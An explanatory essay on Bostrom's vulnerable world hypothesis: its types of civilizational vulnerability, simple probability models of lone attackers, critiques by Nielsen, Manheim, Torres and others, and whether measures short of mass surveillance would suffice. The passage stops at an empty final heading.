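# Global Surveillance and Preventive Governance as Remedies for a Vulnerable World

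## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that continued technological development will one day give people capabilities that almost certainly devastate civilization, unless civilization first changes how it polices individuals and settles conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an article in the journal *Global Policy*. The article is best known for his conclusion that general protection would require near-total surveillance of individuals and some authority able to make states cooperate. He offers this as a reason in favor of such powers, to be weighed against the reasons on the other side.

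### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn holds a black one and people keep drawing, someone will eventually draw it. He admits that the picture is too simple. Researchers often have some idea of what they will find, one invention leads to others, and many people draw from the urn at once.

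Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

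Szilard would first think of keeping the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. If he says nothing, they discover it themselves, and before long any inventive student can. Suppose he persuades the President, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists who have lost their jobs try to guess the reason, and some guess right. A few tell their friends to show that they know, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Foreign scientists make the discovery independently.

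The secret also becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of *n* people who know it has an independent probability *p* of revealing it, the probability that it stays secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 500 people and a 1% chance each (invented figures), that probability is less than 1%.

Banning the materials would work no better. No civilization can do without metal. A government could outlaw glassmaking and confiscate windows, but broken glass would litter the landscape for decades, and people would hide batteries. Some people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. One of them with a bomb could not bring civilization down, but hundreds acting independently could. In the scenario he calls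 optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under informers, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

This scenario is fictional and is not evidence that such a technology remains to be discovered. But it illustrates that if a weapon of that kind needed only common knowledge and common materials, the controls that have worked tolerably well for real nuclear weapons would fail.

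### The definition

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He doesn't specify a date or a technology. He defines "technology" very broadly, so a black ball could be a machine, a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people.

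The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for today's world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably detect and stop a forbidden act before someone carries it out, even an act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Well-run states try hard to prevent murder and still have murders.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves problems of cooperation between states, least of all where their vital security interests are at stake.
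- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" also has a threshold, which is the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% would be about 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

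Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction, though he mentions a version that sets it close to that. He wants a harm just grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. This choice builds a value judgment into the definition, and someone who fears permanent tyranny more than a terrible disaster from which humanity recovers could fairly ask for a higher threshold.

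There are four types of vulnerability, and they differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals or small groups can devastate civilization. | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain both the ability and the incentive to cause devastation. | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first can wipe out the other's arsenal, so each fears waiting. |
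| Type-2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. | "Worse global warming": ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident, even among well-coordinated actors. | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. |

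The strangelet case is purely an illustration, since physicists who have analyzed it put its probability at next to nothing.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom's hypothesis predicts devastation if technological development continues and the three features of the default condition persist. The possible remedies follow from this definition, because the prediction may no longer hold if any one of these four things changes enough.

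1. If technological development continues in the semi-anarchic default condition, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely.
2. Four changes could achieve stabilization, which means keeping a vulnerability that exists from ending in catastrophe: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.
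3. Restricting technology and changing motives have only limited promise.
4. Preventive policing deals with individuals and small groups, global governance deals with states, and some vulnerabilities call for both.
5. So a general ability to stabilize the world requires much stronger policing and much stronger governance.
6. So, to the extent that the hypothesis is probable, there is a reason to develop them.

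Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance depends heavily on his doubts about restricting technology and changing people's motives. A complete halt to invention is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this mainly delays the danger if destruction remains easier than defense. Changing motives is not enough either, because some weapons would need only one willing user and no campaign of moral improvement reaches everybody.

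A pathogen that one person could make and release, killing billions, is the clearest case for needing both policing and governance. Every state would have to watch its own population closely. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a recording device that AI and human officers monitor. If one state refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, all the others would be exposed, so someone would have to be able to compel it. Even perfect domestic policing does not reduce the danger when two governments are each tempted to strike first.

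Bostrom's claim is about "general" protection. He accepts that narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, protect against particular dangers, and he suggests that it might be prudent in practice to start with them. But they cannot protect against a black ball nobody foresaw. Even policing and governance together would, on his account, stabilize only "most" vulnerabilities. Type-0 seems to be the obvious exception, since by definition such an accident happens to actors who are already well coordinated.

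The argument is also nearly circular, though this does no harm once noticed. A technology counts as a black ball only if ordinary measures fail against it. If cheap vaccines would contain an engineered virus, then the virus never made devastation extremely likely and was not a Type-1 vulnerability. It therefore follows almost automatically that a black ball calls for extraordinary measures, and the real disagreement is about whether any actual technology is a black ball. Critics who answer that vaccines or protective masks would be enough are disputing the right point.

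### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

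He also says this reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle potentially devastating disputes between states. It doesn't support wider powers unless they help secure those. Less reassuringly, the hypothesis doesn't require the power to be legitimate. He notes that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everybody else would be enough.

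On the downsides he says almost nothing, by his own account, because they are already well known. One paragraph lists several, among them despots safe from rebellion, intolerant majorities and a world government that a pernicious ideology captures for good. He warns readers not to take his brevity as a sign that such objections are weak. Still, a large part of the calculation is missing. Put crudely, building the system is worthwhile if

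*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true, *q* the chance that the system would actually avert the devastation, *L* the size of the loss, and *C* the net harm the system would do anyway, tyranny included. Bostrom's article is about the left-hand side. He puts no figure on *p*, has little to say about *q* outside the best case, and leaves *C* to others.

Readers have nonetheless argued over whether Bostrom recommends surveillance. The article opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where he writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in anyone's hands. In some scenarios, he adds, it would need the system before the invention arrives. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version he wrote with Matthew van der Merwe,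 ends by advising people who can influence policing or world governance on the largest scale to bear in mind that it may take fundamental change in those areas to make civilization safe.

In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study threats to humanity's survival, Cremer and Kemp (2021) present Bostrom's article as a case for extreme surveillance and policing that an authoritarian state could take over. They also write in the abstract that the dominant approach in the field "advocates for dangerous mitigation strategies". Bostrom's defenders replied that this reading treats a conditional argument as a proposal and ignores the dangers he lists himself. The critics answered that an author's hedges matter less than what readers take away, especially in a policy journal. The editors of Global Policy, where Bostrom's article appeared, write in their *Editorial Statement* (2014)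 that they aim for research with an impact on senior policymakers.

The defenders are right about the wording, because Bostrom states what a general capacity would require and declines to say whether anyone should build it. But the critics are right about the box, which includes the requirement and some milder measures for biotechnology but leaves out tyranny and the reasons against surveillance. An official who stops reading there would learn the purpose of worldwide surveillance without its drawbacks. Other critics, whose objection doesn't depend on how the box is worded, accept that the argument is only pro tanto but argue that a government with total surveillance might not use it to prevent catastrophe, and might cause one.

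Others had raised similar worries before Bostrom. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, argued in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that industry had until then always had more territory to expand into, but that its effects were now as large as the Earth. The world had become "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. This diagnosis is close to Bostrom's, but von Neumann drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought that banning particular technologies would fail because they are too intertwined with each other and with the underlying sciences, and that it was unreasonable to expect any new cure-all. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for giving up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he feared would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave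 present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. Bostrom added the typology and explicitly linked the danger to policing and world governance.

How much weight Bostrom's argument should carry in judging a proposal depends on several questions. Does the technology in question create a vulnerability, and if so, of which type? Would something short of mass surveillance be enough? If not, what would monitoring everyone involve, and would it catch the one person who poses the danger? What powers would a world authority need over governments that believe their survival is at stake? How likely are such powers to lead to lasting tyranny, and is it wise to build them before a specific danger is in sight? Less drastic options may be available, such as controls limited to one dangerous field, or monitoring that is accountable to the public. The same questions now apply to artificial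 intelligence. What type of vulnerability does it create, and would the existing proposals to monitor and limit it worldwide address that type?

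## How to tell whether a technology opens a vulnerability

Whether a technology opens a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense depends on who could use it to cause harm, how many such actors there are, what would motivate them, and how much harm one act does. These factors also determine the type of vulnerability. Type-1 requires very unusual motives, Type-2a and Type-2b require only ordinary ones such as fear or profit, and in Type-0 nobody intends harm.

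### Where the lines fall

Bostrom shows where a Type-1 vulnerability begins by changing one or two facts at a time. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is clearly a vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall just short of one because, although a well-funded terrorist group would be far more dangerous than it is now, most cities would probably escape. "Moderately easy bio-doom" keeps the five people and the year but replaces the bomb with a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. This is a vulnerability because only one team anywhere has to succeed, and Bostrom expects that one would, probably within a few years.

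So a technology that is harder to use can still open a vulnerability if each use is more destructive. The test is how many successful attacks it would take to devastate civilization. The pathogen would take one, while "easy nukes" would take hundreds, carried out by people acting independently. A weapon that worked only if hundreds of people cooperated would be much less worrying, because they would have to find each other and keep the plan secret.

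The number of capable actors matters much less for a Type-2a vulnerability. If only one in a million governments would launch a nuclear first strike, there would be little cause for alarm if a handful had that ability. The danger arises when a normal government would see good reason to strike. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after an attack, largely because neither could reliably find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario removes this ability to retaliate by supposing that submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area. The warheads are no more powerful, so better sensors alone can open a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, data processing and drones are already weakening deterrence, especially for states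 with small arsenals.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the real Cold War was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of getting through it without a nuclear war was below 50%, but also cites two prominent scholars, Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the risk was always very low. If experts disagree this much about a case they can study in the archives, we should not expect to diagnose a future one precisely.

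In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, very many people pursuing money and convenience cause the harm, without any need for a fanatic or a superpower. To make warming a threat to civilization, he has to imagine a climate far more sensitive than it is, perhaps cheaper fossil fuels and costlier alternatives, and no way to cool the planet artificially. He admits in a note that complex life might never have evolved under such a climate, since carbon dioxide levels were once about ten times higher than today. He suggests that a more realistic version would involve an industrial chemical like CFCs (which damage the ozone layer and are strong greenhouse gases), but useful on a much larger scale and slower to show its effects.

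Type-0 is the hardest to separate from the rest. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the scientists had made a mistake like this in the earlier calculation, a scenario Bostrom raises, the 1945 test would have ended all life on land.

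Bostrom doesn't accept this as a clean example of a pure accident, although it looks like one. Suppose the scientists had known of a 1% chance of ignition and had needed ten more years to rule it out. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared a German bomb. Rivalry would then have caused the disaster, which makes it Type-2a with a gamble in place of a deliberate attack. The test for Type-0 is therefore whether people would have proceeded even without rivals. Physicists running a collider that unexpectedly destroys the Earth would more or less pass it, although Bostrom points out that those who fund such experiments may value the results more than the public does. The distinction matters because an agreement between governments could have given the scientists the ten years, but it does nothing about a danger that all the governments have overlooked.

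### The arithmetic of Type-1

Suppose that *N* people are capable of an attack and that each of them, independently, has a probability *p* of being willing to attempt it in a given period. The chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is very close to 1 − *e*^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. With a million capable people and a *p* of one in a million, this comes to about 63%. On average there is one willing person, but sometimes there are two or three and sometimes none. Attempts can also fail. If each has a chance *s* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*. The following figures are for a million capable people, with one attempt in ten succeeding.

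| Chance that each person is willing (*p*) | At least one attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten, and a hundredfold difference in *p* can change the chance of catastrophe from 63% to 1%.

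The outcome depends even more sharply on *p* when each weapon destroys one city. If a billion people are capable, *p* is one in a million, and half of attempts succeed, the expected number of destroyed cities is 500, and at least 300 are practically certain to be destroyed. If *p* is ten times smaller, the expected number is 50, and reaching 300 is practically impossible. Destroying 50 cities would be the worst violence in history, but it might not kill 15% of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold.

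The period also matters, because a small annual risk adds up. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, treats *p* as an annual chance and shows that the median time until the first attack is about 0.7/(*N* × *p*) years. To estimate *N* for a future genetic technique, he searched a database of biomedical research and found about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending civilization, the median would be 3.8 years.

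This is not a forecast, because the technique is hypothetical, the model assumes that it never fails, and Sotos himself says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The result also depends on what counts as the end. He describes an earlier model in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing something that kills about half of humanity. Extinction takes 8,000 years on average in that model, but its figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, and the first attack would already be more than three times as deadly as Bostrom's threshold requires.

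The formula also assumes that every actor has the same *p*. A second calculation in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows how much one exception can matter. With 2,755 capable actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15% chance per year instead, the median falls to 4.2 years, because that actor poses a far greater danger than the other 2,754 combined.

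Uncertainty about *p* itself has the opposite effect, so putting a best-guess average into the formula overstates the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that *p* is one in 100,000 for everybody, and a 90% chance that it is one in 100 million (invented figures). The average is about one in a million. With a million capable people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 11%, whereas the average would give 63%, because in the likelier case there is probably no one willing to try.

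The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would give everyone the idea, so *p* would rise afterward. But some weapons require years of training, which may filter out many of the people most inclined to use them. The relevant *p* is the one among capable people, which could be much lower than in the general population.

### Who would do it

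Torres (2016) remarked in *Who would destroy the world?* that researchers on existential risk had hardly discussed what sort of person would do this if they had the means. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines "doomsday buttons" within everyone's reach. Someone who pressed one to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This excludes states and most terrorists. Al-Qaeda has used suicide bombers, but it wants to change the world and see its own side survive. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start Armageddon but expected its own members to live through it. In 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves but did not attack anyone else. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone else.

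Torres worries more about individuals, such as school shooters who kill at random and then kill themselves, and thinks some of them would have pressed the doomsday button. This is plausible but speculative. Wanting to kill every child on Earth is much more extreme than hating one's classmates, and nobody has ever had the chance to press such a button.

Torres's two conditions, though, are stricter than Bostrom's threshold requires. Someone can kill over a billion people while planning to survive and believing that the survivors will be better off. By that standard, Aum Shinrikyo certainly belongs on the list. Bostrom adds al-Qaeda, since both groups sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. Torres's later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization,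 starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal, and only the last requires that everybody die.

So far such people have had little success. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the subway attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands, and the cult also looked for a device to cause earthquakes. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude in *Existential Terrorism* that several violent groups have been interested in harm on this scale but that their ambition "vastly outweighed their capability".

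This record is reassuring about the present. It is also some evidence about *s*, the chance of success, for tasks as hard as Bostrom's "moderately easy" ones, because Aum Shinrikyo was well-resourced and still fell far short of its goals. But it is little evidence about a technology that makes mass killing trivial, because attackers' lack of skill would then no longer protect anyone.

The absence of a catastrophe so far also does not put a useful limit on *p*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people had been able to devastate civilization for the past 20 years and none had tried. A standard statistical rule of thumb would give 95% confidence that the annual *p* was below about one in 67,000. If a million people had that ability, a *p* just under that limit would still mean about 15 attempts a year. Twenty years without an attempt therefore would not show whether *p* is high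 enough to make the future very dangerous or so small that it hardly matters.

Skeptics object that very few people want a global catastrophe. Most people who use violence have a purpose, and others can deter them or bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and probably more isolated and less competent. Bostrom replies that some fraction of humanity would choose any action, however reckless or self-defeating. He lists motives such as hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He compares them to the motives of malicious hackers, although he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

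Bostrom's reply works well for "easy nukes", where a global catastrophe doesn't require anyone to want one. It is enough for hundreds of people to each want to destroy one city for their own reasons, and an extortionist may not even want that. The reply is much weaker for the pathogen that kills billions, because whoever releases it has to want deaths on that scale. It also shows only that *p* is greater than zero. That is consistent with a *p* of one in ten billion, which would give a risk of one in 10,000 with a million capable people.

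Membership of the apocalyptic residual can also change. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that researchers should study which experiences, such as repression, turn people into members, rather than imagine a fixed list of them. If he is right, policy partly determines *p* and can lower it as well as raise it.

Accidents complicate the assessment further. Torres thinks that many more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose, and points out that even strictly regulated government laboratories have mishandled dangerous viruses. Sotos includes such errors in his *p*, but Bostrom's definition of Type-1 excludes them because it refers only to the apocalyptic residual. Millions of careless hobbyists working with pathogens also fit Type-0 poorly, because rules could prevent the disaster if everyone followed them. They seem closest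 to Type-2b, except that each hobbyist adds a small risk rather than a small amount of damage. The distinction matters when designing a remedy, because training, fines or better equipment might make a careless hobbyist safer but would not stop someone who wants to kill a billion people.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

These questions work for a technology that someone can describe. The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't specify a technology or a date, so no number of safe years would refute it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) concludes that nobody can test it in the usual sense. He grants that someone could refute the optimists by inventing a cheap way to kill everyone. But this wouldn't show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable, and the result would come too late to be useful.

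Nielsen proposes an optimistic counterpart to Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He deliberately doesn't make it the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis and treats the two as ends of a scale, so someone who thinks there is a one in three chance of ever reaching such capabilities believes neither. Nielsen also writes of civilization being extinguished, a worse outcome than Bostrom's hypothesis requires, so a world could be friendly in Nielsen's sense and still lose a billion people.

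Nielsen says that he assumed a friendly world for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still do without having argued for it. His reason for doubt is that nature has surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The energy such bombs need doesn't explain why they are hard to make. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity.

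He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen fire and would have no reason to suspect that it was possible. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread through the sand and consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry. The example shows that a civilization could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without noticing, though it is not evidence about the Earth.

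Nielsen gives some weight to the argument that if such a thing were easy, it would already have happened by chance, but thinks it is weak when applied to deliberate invention. Even over billions of years, random events produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

Nielsen points out that a technology's danger also depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and fire-resistant materials. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems can already recognize. So one can't say whether a technology is a black ball without specifying what other technologies and institutions exist at the time, including any antidotes. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that vulnerabilities can open and close. A diagnosis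 therefore needs a date, and someone has to repeat it when the surroundings change.

Ćirković is more hopeful about finding black balls in advance. Since each technology grows out of others, he argues, researchers could map the connections and identify dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. This seems promising for inventions a few steps from existing ones, but less so for the discoveries Bostrom fears most, which nobody foresees. A detailed map of ways to destroy civilization would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen admits that as a scientist he feels drawn to proving that such ways exist, but he thinks scientists ought to resist. If they do, responsible people will avoid producing the most convincing evidence for the hypothesis.

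One can tell with some confidence whether a particular technology opens a vulnerability, and each one that comes close is a reason to take the general hypothesis more seriously. But any single figure for the probability that the world is vulnerable is a judgment about how surprising nature will be, and Nielsen observes that people's expectations about this differ with their training.

### Collapse without a black ball

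Civilization might collapse even if the urn contains no black ball. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that white and gray balls could be enough if they accumulate. New technologies depend on older ones and on each other. He proposes that if development continues indefinitely, the system will become so fragile that a shock big enough to bring it down is almost certain to come.

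Manheim's basic model uses the same arithmetic as the one for willing attackers, with components in place of people. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). A system of 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of failure, has a 63% chance of failing. Manheim contrasts a modern farm with an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbors. The modern farm depends on satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, and a server failure would affect many farms at once.

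Manheim adds that fragile parts lead to a general collapse only if three other conditions hold. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, because the old equipment and skills are gone. Failures must be rare enough that people build far beyond the point of safety before anything goes wrong. And failures must spread from one system to another or have a common cause. Because of the second condition, moderate spending on safety can make things worse by preventing the small failures that would have served as warnings.

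He has good evidence that hidden common dependencies exist. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. He also explains that companies spend too little on resilience because a company can lose no more than its own existence, so it has no financial reason to prevent the further damage its failure would do to others.

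This is still far from showing that collapse is nearly inevitable. Manheim's examples include a shortage of metallic paint, which is an inconvenience, and none of them came anywhere near killing 15% of humanity. His simple formula also leaves out the substitutes that real economies can often find. He notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, and he lists developments that would refute his argument: new technologies might favor robustness over efficiency, resources might become so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or people might get much better at finding weak points in advance.

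Manheim presents accumulated fragility as a fifth possibility beside Bostrom's four types. But it looks much like Type-2b, because many companies each save a little money by cutting spare capacity and together create a danger that none of them intended. Manheim himself compares it to pollution. In his view, restricting technology or strengthening global governance could reduce this risk, but preventive policing could not, because it would have no forbidden act to intercept. A rule requiring companies to disclose their suppliers' suppliers might have revealed the shared pigment factory, but watching every employee of every carmaker would not have.

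## Whether anything short of mass surveillance would be enough

Bostrom arrives at surveillance partly by elimination, since he doubts that restricting technology, changing people's motives or several more specific measures would work as general solutions. But a measure that fails as a general solution can still be enough for the particular technology someone is worried about.

### Giving up dangerous technology

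Giving up particular lines of research is much more realistic than halting all invention. Bostrom gives the example of enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to build bombs in secret. He thinks researchers should not pursue it, and that the world would be better off if enrichment became harder.

Some of his critics object that companies building civilian power stations are the most likely to obey a ban, while a government that wants a bomb will ignore it. This is a good objection to banning an existing method, but a weaker one to never developing it, because a government can't copy what nobody has invented. Targeted restraint could help with any type of vulnerability whose cause people recognize early enough, but not with Type-0, where the risk is hidden, or with a discovery that surprises everyone.

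Differential technological development has the same limitation, since nobody can slow down dangerous inventions without some idea of which ones they are. But it does not require stopping a technology for good. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a vaccine is worth much more before the virus than after it. Bostrom also answers the scientist who says somebody else would make the discovery anyway. The scientist's work is a waste of money if it does not bring the discovery forward, and if it does, even a month's delay could matter.

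Differential development only buys time where attack stays easier than defense, and Bostrom suspects that nuclear explosions may be such a case.

### Changing people's motives

The effect of changing people's motives depends on how many people have to change. For a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few governments may have to. The "safe first strike" scenario, for example, would be much less alarming if the two nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

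For Type-2b vulnerabilities, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a certain share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. Because most people give so little to charity, he guesses that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic and this threshold rose from 1% to 2%, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving were between those figures. He concedes that the guess may be too pessimistic, since people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

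Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If it lets an average person kill a million people, he considers it roughly as likely that it would let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to reach his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would then be 1,200, 120, 12, two or one. If 8,000 people are willing and able to attack, halving their number to 4,000 still leaves enough in all five cases. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

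The general calculation is short. Let *R* be the number of willing attackers and *M* the number needed for devastation, and suppose that *M* is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10^*k*. As long as *R* is within that range, the probability that *R* is enough is log₁₀(*R*)/*k*. Replacing *R* with *R*/2 lowers this probability by

log₁₀(2)/*k* ≈ 0.30/*k*,

which is 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 points if *k* is 6. These are points of probability, so if the risk was 50% to begin with, a drop of 5 points removes a tenth of it. A tenfold reduction in the residual would do considerably more, lowering the probability by 1/*k*, or 33 and 17 points.

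This result depends on the apocalyptic residual being fairly large. If one attacker is enough and the expected number of people willing and able to attack is only 0.1, halving that number cuts the risk from about 10% to about 5%. So anyone who thinks such people are extremely rare should be more hopeful than Bostrom about reducing their number.

Ćirković proposes to do this by deradicalizing people and opposing totalitarian movements. He suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant part of the residual, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel isn't evidence of how many such people there are, but Ćirković plausibly warns that creeping surveillance could radicalize some of the people it is supposed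 to stop. On Bostrom's assumptions the damage would be limited, because doubling the residual adds the same 0.30/*k* that halving it removes. But if the residual is tiny, doubling it nearly doubles the risk.

### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Keeping a discovery secret mostly delays its spread, because other people can make it independently. Bostrom describes a poor record of suppressing information even in the United States, where the law has since 1946 treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they are created. The magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the government. Federal agencies also failed to stop the spread of strong encryption. When scientists argued over whether to publish certain bird flu results, the controversy probably drew more attention to them than quiet publication would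 have. Bostrom adds that this record may be misleading, because a successful suppression would leave no public trace.

Restricting materials has worked better. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who knew a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he refused to describe it. Cities are protected from such a bomb largely because plutonium is hard to make and governments control it. Controlling materials can deal with many gray balls, and with a Type-1 danger that depends on something scarce. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as in the "easy nukes" scenario.

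Deterrence works on people with ordinary motives. A state can fine a polluter afterward, and with Type-2b vulnerabilities it usually doesn't matter if a few people escape punishment. Between nuclear powers, deterrence works only as long as each can retaliate. It doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to die, even if the police are certain to identify them.

Greater caution is most useful against Type-0 vulnerabilities, as when physicists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Even then, one laboratory's caution achieves little if others soon do the same work carelessly. In an arms race, the cautious side may fall behind. Risk assessment reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, and Bostrom warns that it can increase it if attackers learn from the assessment what to look for.

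He judges these measures one at a time, although a government would presumably combine them. Suppose that five independent measures each stopped half of all attacks. Only one attack in 32 would get through. If 500 people each tried to destroy a city, about 16 would succeed, which would be horrific but far below the threshold for civilizational devastation. If 500 people each tried to release a pathogen that kills billions, about 16 would also succeed, and a single success would be enough to cross that threshold. A combination of imperfect measures can therefore remove some Type-1 vulnerabilities completely but do almost nothing about others.

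### Could faster progress be safer?

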